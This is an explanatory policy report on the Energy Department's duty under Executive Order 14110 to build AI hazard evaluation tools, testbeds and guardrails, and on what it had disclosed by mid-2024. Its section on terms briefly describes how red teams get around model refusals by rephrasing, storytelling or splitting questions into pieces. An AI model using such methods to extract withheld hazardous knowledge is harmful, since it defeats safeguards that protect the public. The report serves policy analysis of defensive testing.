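# The US Department of Energy's duty to build AI model evaluation tools and testbeds under Executive Order 14110

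## What are the Energy Department's laboratories, and why did an AI order turn to them?

Executive Order 14110 was a long set of instructions on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden gave to US government agencies on October 30, 2023. ChatGPT had been public for eleven months, and companies were releasing stronger models, but Congress had not yet passed a law to regulate them. The order, formally titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers subjects including fraud, discrimination, patents, health care and visas for engineers. Its first principle is that AI must be safe and secure, which requires, in the order's words, "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems, along with ways to reduce their risks before anyone uses them. One worry was that a powerful model might make it much easier for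 people without expertise to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In section 4.1(b) of Executive Order 14110, Biden gave the Secretary of Energy a large part of the job of building the tests. The instruction stood until President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. The US Department of Energy (DOE) also builds the country's nuclear weapons, which helps explain an otherwise odd choice.

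### The department and its laboratories

DOE descends from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs. After the war, Congress debated whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy. It chose civilians, and in 1946 it gave the project's laboratories and factories to a new Atomic Energy Commission. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Three years later, with the country short of oil, it combined the weapons programme, energy research and several energy agencies in a new cabinet department, DOE.

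The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024) reports about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees, or roughly six contractor employees for every civil servant, at laboratories, weapons plants and clean-up sites. Those figures are now dated, since Wu and Smith (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, describe a major loss of DOE staff during 2025.

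The reason lies in how the 17 national laboratories are run. In the 1940s the government wanted to keep control of bomb materials while still using the academic scientists and industrial firms that had made the Manhattan Project succeed, so it owned the sites and paid others to run them. Sixteen of the laboratories still work this way, according to Anderson's *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which Anderson directed and which the government runs itself. In 2020 the operators included Princeton University at the plasma physics laboratory in New Jersey, the nonprofit Battelle Memorial Institute at Pacific Northwest, and a company named Triad National Security at Los Alamos, according to a list from the laboratory directors' council (NLDC, 2021).

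DOE sets the mission and provides most of the money. The contractor hires the scientists and collects a fee, which averages less than 3.5% of a laboratory's annual operating costs, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. If the department is unhappy with a contractor, it can replace it without breaking up the laboratory. When a president gives the Secretary of Energy a technical task, as the AI order did, the people who do the work are mostly not federal employees, and they receive the instruction through a contract and a budget.

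Three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Congress created NNSA in a 1999 law, after allegations that nuclear secrets had leaked to China under DOE's direct management. NNSA is a semi-autonomous body inside the department, and its administrator is a DOE under secretary who works under the direction of the Secretary. It keeps the nuclear stockpile safe and working, supports the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, and tries to prevent nuclear proliferation and terrorism. Its counterterrorism work includes training emergency teams to find and disable a terrorist's nuclear device. Its specialists also study the kinds of device that a terrorist group might build, so they are well placed to judge how much a chatbot would add to what an amateur bomb-maker could work out alone.

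The Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) is much smaller, with $190 million for fiscal year 2026, and focuses on the energy supply. The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a Sector Risk Management Agency that leads federal dealings with the sector's owners and operators about threats. According to the office's budget request, the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, DOE holds that role for energy and the Secretary has delegated it to CESER. The Department of Energy's *CESER Strategic Plan* (2026) traces the role to a 2015 transport act that amended the Federal Power Act, and to the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021. CESER passes threat intelligence to utilities, coordinates the federal response when a storm or an attack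 cuts off power, and looks for security flaws in the digital components of energy equipment.

DOE set up the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies in response to the order. Section 5.2(g) gave the Secretary 180 days to establish an office that would coordinate work on AI and similar technologies across DOE's programmes and all 17 laboratories. Six weeks after the order, the office had a director, Helena Fu, who told a House committee that the department was still setting it up. The office kept its name for about two years. It became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps in a reorganization in November 2025, according to *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (McKenzie, 2025) and *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization Chart* (McDonald, Hantson and colleagues, 2025). FedScoop suggested that some of its functions might have gone to a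 new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The reorganization kept CESER and barely changed NNSA.

### Why they looked suited to testing AI

Suppose a tester asks a model how to build part of a nuclear weapon and gets a confident answer. The model is dangerous if the answer is correct, but the answer may be useless to a bomb-maker if it is wrong. Checking it requires someone who knows the correct answer, which for nuclear weapons is often secret by law.

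The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced a 1946 act, according to an old Department of Energy (DOE) pamphlet, and kept that act's class of secrets called Restricted Data. DOE's *Restricted Data* defines the class as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. The definition depends on the subject matter, regardless of who wrote the information down. The Act also gives DOE authority over Restricted Data for the whole government, as the department stated in the Federal Register (2018) when it was revising its rules.

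Under the Department of Energy's (DOE's) personnel security rules, a person can see classified information only with a clearance, a need to know that particular information, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. An older DOE guide for job applicants says that the department's clearances, unlike those of other agencies, permit access to Restricted Data. A typical employee of an AI company has none of these. The company can ask its model about weapons, but it cannot lawfully check the answers against classified information unless DOE gives some company employees access or does the checking itself.

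Fu (2023), in *Testimony of Helena Fu*, made a broader version of this argument to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on December 13, 2023. She said industry could not know all the relevant threats because the intelligence agencies and the national security establishment hold much of the information. She added that companies invest in what their markets reward, so government has to help limit harms that fall on everyone else. She said DOE could contribute laboratories with more than 70,000 employees and four of the ten fastest publicly benchmarked supercomputers in the world. One of these, Frontier, was then the fastest and had been the first American machine to reach exascale speed, a billion billion calculations a second.

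The official was pitching her own department to the committee that oversees it, and the items on the list deserve different weights. The legal position on Restricted Data is the strongest, because it comes from statute and no company or university can reproduce it. The supercomputers are useful for training models and for running AI on secret data inside a secure site, but they matter less for testing, because questioning a finished chatbot takes far less computing power than training one. Testers most need access to the model, and in 2023 the strongest models belonged to private companies.

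The case was also weaker for biology and chemistry. DOE laboratories had relevant skill; Fu mentioned a prize-winning project in which they and their partners trained a language model on virus genomes to study how the virus behind COVID-19 evolves. But the Atomic Energy Act gives DOE no control over dangerous knowledge about germs or nerve agents, and many experts in those subjects work in universities, companies and other agencies. The department had a stronger case on energy infrastructure because of CESER's statutory role. Judging whether a model's advice on attacking a substation would work requires knowing how the equipment fails, and CESER deals with the owners and manufacturers of that equipment every day.

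Some of the work was apparently under way already. Fu testified that NNSA laboratories were assessing how AI could improve an adversary's understanding of nuclear threat devices, and that NNSA was working with industry to analyse the outputs of AI models. She described this among the department's existing activities, much earlier in her testimony than the tasks in Biden's order. That placement does not show when the work started, but it suggests that at least part of the nuclear testing would have happened without the order.

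### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to executive branch agencies. A president can use one to direct a cabinet secretary to write a plan by a certain date, set up an office, or assign existing staff to a new problem.

An executive order cannot supply money. The Constitution leaves spending to Congress, so section 13 of the 2023 order made everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Secretary of Energy had to pay for any new tests out of budgets that Congress had approved, or ask for more. An order also cannot create new legal powers over private companies. When Biden wanted AI developers to report on the training of their most powerful models, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950. Under section 13, the order also created no rights that anyone could enforce in court, so no outsider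 could have used it to sue if the department had missed a deadline.

An executive order cannot bind the next president, who can revoke it with a signature, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office. Revocation ends the order's instructions but does not repeal any statute, so NNSA's mission, DOE's authority over Restricted Data and its role in the energy sector do not depend on whether an AI order is in force.

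### Evaluations, red teams, guardrails and testbeds

Four terms describe the work that Biden assigned to DOE, and the 2023 order defines only two of them.

The order does not define *model evaluation*. The phrase ordinarily means a structured test of what an AI model can do or can be made to output. A simple evaluation consists of a fixed set of questions, the model's answers and a method of scoring them.

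Section 3 of the order defines *AI red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer, and the testers usually use adversarial methods. If a model refused a forbidden question, a plain evaluation might record the refusal, while a red team would keep trying, perhaps by rephrasing the question, putting it in a story, or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces.

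A *guardrail*, which the order mentions without defining, is a measure that stops or reduces harmful outputs. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests or put a filter between the model and the user. Guardrails complicate testing because a model that refuses to answer may still contain the knowledge, which someone could extract by getting around the refusal. The drafters of the order recognized this, so a model can fall into their high-risk category even if it comes with technical safeguards against misuse.

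The term *testbed* causes the most trouble because its definition is broad enough to cover two very different things. Section 3 defines it as any facility or mechanism with the equipment for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of new technologies such as AI, so that people can judge how well they work and how easy they are to use.

"Testbed" can refer to two kinds of test, much as Americans use "road test" both for engineers measuring a new car's acceleration and fuel consumption and for an examiner checking whether a teenager stops at red lights. An excellent result in the first kind is no evidence about the second. In a testbed for AI chips, researchers install an experimental processor, run standard programs on it, and measure how fast it works and how much electricity it draws. They don't evaluate the content of the programs' output. In a testbed for model behaviour, testers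 send the model requests, some of them hostile, and experts judge whether the answers would help someone do harm.

DOE did both kinds of work, and the order's wording blurs them. Section 4.1(b) is about testbeds for assessing what AI systems can do, including the hazards they pose. Section 5.2(g), on climate and clean energy, refers to using the department's "AI testbeds" to build new foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others then adapt, and for that the department would need computing hardware. Fu's testimony also uses the word for a rig that connects real grid equipment to a simulation so that researchers can practise detecting cyberattacks. When DOE announces an "AI testbed", then, it may mean a rack of experimental processors that nobody has used to test models for hazards.

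## What did the order require of the department?

The Department of Energy's duty to build AI model evaluation tools and testbeds takes up five sentences in section 4.1(b) of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It is one of many requirements in the order. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, a project led by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, divides the order more finely, into 150 requirements.

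### Section 4.1(b), clause by clause

The order gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to "develop" a plan for DOE's AI model evaluation tools and testbeds and, "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations", to "implement" it. The more natural reading is that only the plan was due by then, and that the department would build the tools and testbeds as money came in. On that reading, the building had no deadline, because Biden set no later date for it. Read strictly, the deadline covered both developing and implementing the plan, so the department would have had to plan and build everything in nine months.

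DOE had to implement the plan only as far as the law and available funds allowed, but the order put no such condition on writing it. A shortage of funds could therefore excuse DOE from building a tool, but it would have been a poor excuse for having no plan.

Biden also told the Secretary to coordinate with other Sector Risk Management Agencies, DOE's counterparts for other kinds of infrastructure. Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker of the order listed eight besides DOE: the Departments of Agriculture, Defense, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Transportation and the Treasury, the General Services Administration, and the Environmental Protection Agency. DOE would need help from some of these agencies to judge, for example, whether a model's advice on contaminating a water supply would work. The Secretary could decide which of them to involve, if any.

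The order required DOE to use "existing solutions where possible". The last sentence of the order's paragraph repeats the instruction without "where possible", which looks like a drafting slip, since there may be no existing test for a new danger. The instruction was sensible because AI companies and universities already had their own tests, and NNSA's laboratories were already assessing nuclear risks from AI, as Fu told Congress. But it makes the order's effect harder to judge, because DOE could comply partly by continuing earlier work, and a tool that existed in July 2024 may not have resulted from the order.

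A harder requirement was that the tools and testbeds be able to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", which meant that DOE had to build tests for models that did not exist yet. If the best model of 2023 correctly answered 30 of a laboratory's 100 questions about chemical weapons and its successor answered 98, the test would have almost no room to show further improvement, and the laboratory would have to write a new one. Testers can reduce this problem by including questions far too hard for any current model. They can also give a current model extra training, better software tools or many attempts at each question, to estimate what a later model might do unaided. The order does not define "near-term". A plan that looked six months ahead would comply, and so would one that looked three years ahead, although they would need quite different tests.

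DOE's tools had to cover "at a minimum" six kinds of threat or hazard: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. Since nonproliferation is a goal rather than a threat, the drafters presumably meant answers that would help a country or group get nuclear weapons, for instance by enriching uranium or evading export controls, as distinct from answers about the weapon itself. The list omits radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and AI that evades human control through deception, although both appear in the order's definition of a high-risk model. Cyberattacks have no category of their own and are covered mainly under critical infrastructure. Because the list was a minimum, DOE could have added any of these without further instruction from the president.

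The tools had to examine a model's ability to generate outputs that "may represent" such a hazard. A tester could meet this low standard by showing that an answer might be dangerous, without showing that it would help a would-be attacker more than a textbook or a search engine would. The order allowed but did not require DOE to study whether models provide that extra help, a question that matters more for policy and is much harder to answer.

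The Secretary had to do all this "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". A good test of weapons knowledge needs an answer key, and an answer key about nerve agents is itself dangerous. DOE also builds nuclear weapons, and the limit meant its staff could not use this project to find out whether a commercial model might improve an American warhead. Biden put nearly the same limit on the Department of Homeland Security's study of AI and weapons, but he did not appoint anyone to check that either department followed it.

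DOE also had to develop guardrails that reduce the risks. These would protect people only if developers used them, which the order did not require. The order also did not specify how much the guardrails had to reduce the risks.

Finally, the Secretary had to consult AI companies, academics, civil society and third-party evaluators (outside organizations that test models), "as appropriate".

Early summaries of section 4.1(b) were imprecise. The day after Biden signed the order, the Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023) listed the evaluation tools and guardrails among the work DOE would lead, but left out the plan, its deadline and the need to anticipate future models. It mentioned DOE's AI testbeds only as a means of building new models. The National Law Review's *Biden Administration Executive Order on AI* (2023), an article on the energy sector, described DOE as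 coordinating with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, on rigorous standards and red-team tests. Those standards and tests fall under section 4.1(a), where Commerce leads. Biden did not prescribe red-teaming in section 4.1(b), though it would be a reasonable way to do the work.

### The department's other duties

Section 4.1(a) gave Commerce, acting through NIST, the same 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and red-teaming. Within the same period, Commerce also had to coordinate with DOE and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, to make "testing environments, such as testbeds" available to developers. DOE's own tools were for finding particular hazards, while Commerce's testing environments were to support the development of safe AI more generally. Biden did not say whether one facility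 could serve both purposes.

DOE was an adviser on the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Section 4.4(a) gave Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone make such weapons and to send the president a report, after consulting DOE's experts, among others. DOE's announcement reversed these roles, describing an evaluation by DOE and the White House science office in consultation with Homeland Security. DOE also had an advisory role in the White House science office's framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and in guidelines by a council of federal data officials for checking whether government data could help someone build a weapon.

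Section 4.3(a) required the agencies responsible for infrastructure, including DOE for the energy sector, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and every year afterwards. DOE's assessment covered what could go wrong when a utility adopts AI, while its work under section 4.1(b) concerned the harmful outputs a user could get from an AI model.

Most of the remaining tasks had little to do with dangerous models. Under section 5.2(b), DOE had 120 days to set up a pilot programme to help train 500 new researchers by 2025. Under section 5.2(g), which also created the coordinating office, DOE had to publish a report on AI and the electric grid, develop tools for building scientific models, and work with companies and universities on climate risks. Section 9 required NSF to work with DOE to fund a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data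 without exposing it, for instance by computing on encrypted records. DOE also had to help the State Department and the US Agency for International Development write a global AI research agenda, and the Energy Secretary got a seat on a new White House AI Council.

### What the order left out

The order did not give DOE the power to make companies hand over their models. The department's laboratories could download published models and pay for access to chatbots, but they needed a company's consent to test an unreleased model or a version without guardrails. The need for consent was a serious limit, because a model with guardrails may refuse to give information that it could otherwise provide.

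The paragraph provided no money, and it required the Secretary to build the tools but not to use them on any model. Biden set no score at which a model would count as hazardous and attached no consequence to a bad result. He also did not require DOE to update the tools or the plan, although he called for the sector risk assessments every year.

DOE did not have to publish the plan or any results. Section 4.1(b) names no recipient, so DOE did not have to send them to anyone either. The order usually required one or the other. The Treasury had to issue a public report on AI and cybersecurity in banking, DOE had to issue one on AI and the grid, and Homeland Security had to send its weapons study to the president.

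The lack of a pass mark is easier to defend than the lack of a public account. Nobody in 2023 knew what score on a weapons test should worry a government, so any pass mark would have been a guess. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold a nuclear test's questions and answers, and often its results, but a weaker reason to publish nothing at all. The order required Homeland Security only to report to the president on its study of much the same dangers, yet it released selected findings in April 2024, as Stanford HAI recorded. DOE could have done something similar with its plan, though it was not obliged to.

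### What companies had to tell the Commerce Department

The order applies mainly to government rather than private companies, according to an entry in a policy database, AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). An important exception is Section 4.2, which directed Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's name for large general-purpose models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The companies had to report how they trained their models and protected the training, who held the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests.

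Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. An exascale machine (10¹⁸ operations a second) would take a little over three years.

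The Defense Production Act gave the reporting requirement its legal force. As Commerce explained in the Federal Register (2024), the act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security held that power by delegation. The bureau sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a standing rule that would require companies to report every quarter, include their plans for the next six months, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time. The answers would be confidential, so the public would have learned little from them.

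Commerce had the power to collect information from companies but not to access their models, and companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run. For the period before NIST wrote its red-teaming guidance, the order specifically named tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Nuclear and chemical weapons were not on that list, though the proposed rule's catch-all for other national security risks might have covered them.

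DOE had a say in setting the thresholds, but section 4.2 did not require Commerce to share the companies' answers with DOE. Commerce could demand test results, but the staff who could judge an answer about nuclear weapons worked at DOE.

### What a complete plan would have contained

The table lists roughly what a DOE plan written in early 2024 would have needed to satisfy every clause of section 4.1(b), and how much of that someone outside the government could check.

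| Clause | What the plan would need | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan within 270 days | A dated document with tasks, milestones and a responsible laboratory for each | Nothing, unless DOE released the plan or confirmed that it was finished |
| Law and appropriations | A cost for each tool and a budget to pay it from | Published budget lines, though not always the spending within a laboratory |
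| Other infrastructure agencies | A decision on which agencies to involve, and for which tests | Whatever those agencies disclosed |
| Existing solutions | A list of available tests, and reasons for building any new ones | Whether DOE had overlooked a published test |
| Near-term extrapolations | A time horizon, a forecast, and tasks too hard for current models | Little at first; later, whether new models had outgrown the tests |
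| Six hazards | At least one tool for each, with experts to grade the answers | Whether DOE named a tool for each hazard, but not the secret questions |
| Defensive purpose | Rules on who may see the tests and what they may use them for | Almost nothing |
| Guardrails | A filter or training method, with measurements of risk before and after | A great deal, if DOE released the guardrail or a company adopted it |
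| Consultation | A list of the groups consulted and what they advised | Most of it, by asking those groups |

The clauses that matter most are harder for outsiders to check. A university can confirm that DOE invited it to a workshop, but not that DOE can recognize a correct answer about a nuclear device. To check the nuclear clause, an outsider would probably have to rely on a statement from DOE or from a company whose model DOE had tested, which could establish that a test took place but hardly that it was a good test.

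The paragraph's literal requirements were also fairly easy to meet. The department could have satisfied most of them with a classified plan, an untried tool for each hazard and a filter that no company had installed.

Stanford HAI researchers found public evidence that agencies had fully carried out 11 of the 21 requirements due within the order's first 90 days and had made progress on another eight. Their tracker has no entry for section 4.1(b) under either public reporting requirements or implementation status. The researchers last updated the implementation status on June 18, 2024, more than five weeks before the plan was due, so the blank is not evidence that DOE failed.

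## What did the department show by July 2024?

On April 29, 2024, three months before the testing plan was due, DOE published a long list of its actions under the order, almost all of them concerning energy. *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America's Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents the report on AI and the electric grid that the order had required, a second report by the laboratories on AI in energy research, and a website of AI tools for scientists. It also lists work on cooling data centres, forecasting their electricity demand, and making chips more efficient. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CESER released its first assessment of AI's risks to the energy system as the White House announced that agencies had finished everything due within 180 days.

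Officials used the term "test bed" for only one item on the list. DOE was spending $13 million on VoltAIc, an initiative to speed up permits for clean energy projects, and had brought in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to develop PolicyAI, a language model test bed for building software that helps with environmental reviews. When Fu described PolicyAI to a Senate committee that September, the team was exploring uses such as extracting information from documents and sorting public comments. Mistakes by PolicyAI might delay a project such as a wind farm, but nobody was using it to test AI models for security risks, such as whether a chatbot could help a terrorist.

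In April, DOE did not mention hazard tests, red-teaming or guardrails. The omission proves little, because the plan was not due until July. It is still slightly odd, because Fu had told the House in December that DOE was already conducting red-teaming tests, which it could have reported. In the same testimony, she listed testbeds for safe AI among DOE's future work.

### The claim of July 26

On the day of the deadline, the White House announced that agencies had reported finishing all of the order's 270-day actions on schedule. Its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), has a short entry on DOE headed "Developed and expanded AI testbeds and model evaluation tools". According to the entry, DOE was using its testbeds to evaluate the safety and security of AI models, especially risks to critical infrastructure,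 energy security and national security. It was also using them to explore new hardware and software, including privacy-enhancing technologies.

The entry is vaguer than the order's text. The White House did not mention the plan, although it was due that day, or name any tool, laboratory or guardrail. Of the six hazards in section 4.1(b), it named critical infrastructure and energy security, and it presumably meant "national security" to cover the other four.

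Other entries in the same announcement are easier to check. They include guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, final documents from NIST and a human rights guide from the State Department, all of which were public. The White House also listed work that was not yet public, including a report on models with freely available weights that Commerce had "prepared and will soon release". An unpublished DOE plan could have counted in the same way.

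### What DOE's testbed page describes

The White House linked to the Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* for details. The page has no date, and DOE seems to have revised it after the deadline. By October 2025 it listed El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, among the fastest computers in the world, but in September 2024 Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory had told senators that El Capitan would arrive "later this year" (hearing record, Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025). The page is therefore better evidence of what DOE has now than of what it had on July 26, 2024.

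DOE reports dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories. They range from single processors to clusters with hundreds of nodes (a node is roughly one computer). DOE runs testbeds and other computers for every category of information it handles, from open science to controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not classified) to classified data.

DOE explains the testbeds' purpose mostly in terms of hardware. Researchers use them to try out new chips, check how reliable the chips are, and prepare programs for the department's larger production machines. No single design suits all of DOE's work, so the laboratories install several and compare their speed and electricity use. The table lists the hardware that DOE describes, with the best available date for each.

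| Hardware | What it is | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Very large processors, each made from a whole silicon wafer, for training models | DOE has worked with the company since its first such machine, launched in 2019 |
| SambaNova | Systems for training models and running them quickly | DOE has used several generations; Argonne had one by 2024 |
| Groq | Chips for running finished models quickly | Argonne had them by 2024 |
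| Frontier, Oak Ridge | Exascale supercomputer with AMD processors | 2022 |
| Aurora, Argonne | Exascale supercomputer with Intel processors | Came online in November 2023 |
| Venado, Los Alamos | Supercomputer with NVIDIA chips that combine two kinds of processor | April 2024 |
| El Capitan, Livermore | Exascale supercomputer with AMD processors | Still to come in September 2024 |
| Intel Loihi and SpiNNaker | "Neuromorphic" chips, which imitate neurons and may save electricity | DOE gives no date |
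| NextSilicon | Chips that rearrange their own circuits to suit a program | DOE gives no date |

Most of this hardware has no special connection with testing models for dangerous answers. Groq designs its chips to run trained models quickly, which would help a tester with 50,000 questions, but the tester could also use ordinary processors in a commercial data centre. The neuromorphic chips are even less relevant, because DOE is trying them to see how much energy they might save.

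Only four sentences on the page concern red-teaming. DOE writes that its teams use the testbeds to red-team AI models and that the results help developers, academics and policymakers. It says the testbeds offer "a neutral platform which can host sensitive data". It also says it is sharing the machines with several government agencies and working with them on tests for risks including weapons of mass destruction and cyber security. It does not name the models, machines or agencies, or give any results.

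The point about sensitive data is the most important of these because it connects the hardware to section 4.1(b). A nuclear weapons specialist cannot type a question containing classified information into a company's chatbot website. But a laboratory that has a copy of the model's weights can run the model on a computer approved for classified work, where the question, the answer and the specialist's assessment of the answer all remain. A classified machine that DOE bought for another purpose could therefore help with hazard testing of a commercial model, provided that the model's developer agreed to install a copy.

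### Who can use the testbeds

Some testbeds are open to outside researchers, who apply through the laboratory that hosts them. Others are available only through joint projects with federal agencies, universities or American companies. DOE says many of its testbeds exist to give the open research community access.

The larger supercomputers have their own programmes. *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (Das, 2024), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, lists four of these programmes, including two that help companies with energy technology and manufacturing. DOE's facilities served nearly 40,000 individual users in fiscal year 2023.

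In January 2024 the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024) announced that the Department of Energy (DOE) would play a key part. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, DOE offered Cerebras, Graphcore, Groq and SambaNova systems at Argonne, as well as Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer. Das cites an estimate that DOE supplied about 90% of the pilot's computing capacity. By July, more than 80 research teams had won access to the pilot's resources, and the White House said that some of the projects would work on AI safety or on detecting deepfakes.

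A graduate student who wants time on an unusual chip has a fair chance of getting it, but DOE's page gives no procedure for asking the department to test a model suspected of giving good advice on nerve agents.

### Old machines, new uses and new tools

The July 26 announcement covers three kinds of things that deserve separate credit. One is DOE's existing hardware testbeds, which the White House could truthfully list but which predate the order. The department says it has been building testbeds for decades, and its Cerebras partnership began about four years before Biden signed the order.

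If DOE expanded its testbeds during the 270 days by adding large computers, it had almost certainly planned them before the order. Fu told the House that Aurora came online in November 2023, days or weeks after the order, and Das notes that exascale machines take years of sustained investment. The same reasoning applies to Venado, which arrived in the middle of the 270 days.

A second kind is existing machines that DOE repurposed for red-teaming. This probably accounts for much of the real work, and it is what "existing solutions" means in the order. The idea was older than the order. In September 2023, Deputy Secretary David Turk said DOE could develop "methods for assessing and red-teaming AI models", as quoted in Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). Three months later, Fu used almost the same sentence in her House testimony, just before she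 described DOE's work on the order. The department seems to have had the proposal ready when the order gave it a legal instruction and a deadline.

Oak Ridge's Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research uses an older machine, Frontier, to run Photon, a newer program that searches for weaknesses in AI models by trying many scenarios at once, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. The announcement is undated, so Photon cannot be counted as work the department had shown by July 2024. Das dates the centre to 2023 and presents it as a response to White House directives, but it may well predate the order, which Biden signed with only two months of 2023 left.

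People use "red-teaming" and "AI security" for several kinds of work, and not all of it belongs under this heading. Section 4.1(b) was mainly about protecting other people from what an attacker might learn from a model. Das describes NNSA exercises that include red-teaming, but their purpose was to stress-test DOE's own cyber defences. Gleason told the Senate committee that Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Pacific Northwest and Livermore had all set up groups to defend AI systems against cyberattack, which protects the models themselves.

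The last kind is new tools for judging what a model can do, and the public record up to July 2024 contains almost nothing about them. The White House claimed such tools without naming any, and DOE's page doesn't list any. Twenty-one months after the deadline, under a different president, the department began publicizing testbeds of this sort for the power grid, starting with Mjölnir in *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

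Fu also said little on this point in her Senate testimony of September 12, 2024, seven weeks after the deadline. She mentioned red-teaming and evaluating whether people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in a single sentence, along with training scientists and speeding up permits. She did not mention a plan or a new evaluation tool. She spent much more time on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a large AI programme that DOE wanted Congress to support, and said it would provide "an independent ability to detect inflection points in model capabilities". Joe Manchin, the committee's chairman, said his bill to create the programme would have the laboratories verify the safety of new language models and set up a risk evaluation programme.

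Fu's testimony suggests that DOE had little capacity of this kind in September 2024, but it is weaker evidence that DOE had none. Fu was arguing for a new programme, and an official seeking money has little reason to dwell on what the department can already do.

### Has anyone outside government seen the plan?

DOE does not appear to have published the plan. Anyone could have requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets an agency hold back classified passages, but it is unclear whether anyone has obtained a copy that way. No laboratory seems to have published a report that attributes a new test to section 4.1(b).

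The department's own advisers did not discuss the plan either. The Secretary had asked her advisory board (SEAB) how DOE should organize itself to carry out the order, and the board replied on July 30, four days after the deadline. SEAB's *Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Department of Energy* (2024) proposed a new internal organization for AI and a small group of outside advisers, but did not discuss tests for dangerous outputs. The board used "guardrails" to mean rules on who may use DOE's computers and for what, whereas the order meant protections built into models. The board also observed that private companies now had more computing power than the national laboratories, which weakens one argument for giving DOE the job.

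The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, was auditing a different AI programme at the time. Its *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) found that DOE's intelligence office had met one of 13 AI requirements from a 2022 law. Most of the others depended on the Director of National Intelligence, who had not yet acted, but DOE itself was responsible for a report to Congress that was more than a year late. The auditors also found that the intelligence office had worked with NNSA so that staff could use Restricted Data on approved computers that host AI models. Testing an AI model on nuclear matters would need that kind of computer, though the auditors did not connect the computers with testing.

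That audit took place because Congress had required it in the law. Section 4.1(b) of Biden's order has no such requirement, and the Inspector General does not seem to have audited the testbed duty. A year later, the Inspector General warned more generally that DOE lacked a department-wide framework for governing AI, as MeriTalk reported in December 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has studied related subjects but not DOE's tests of models built by others. GAO (2025) looked at the federal government's AI requirements, including the rescinded order. In a separate review, GAO analysed the difficulties that 12 agencies reported with generative AI.

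Congress knew about the duty, since the findings of a Senate bill on AI at DOE cite section 4.1(b) as an instruction to the Secretary to lead on testbeds. But in their opening statements at the September hearing, Senators Manchin, John Barrasso (the senior Republican) and Richard Durbin did not ask what had happened to the plan.

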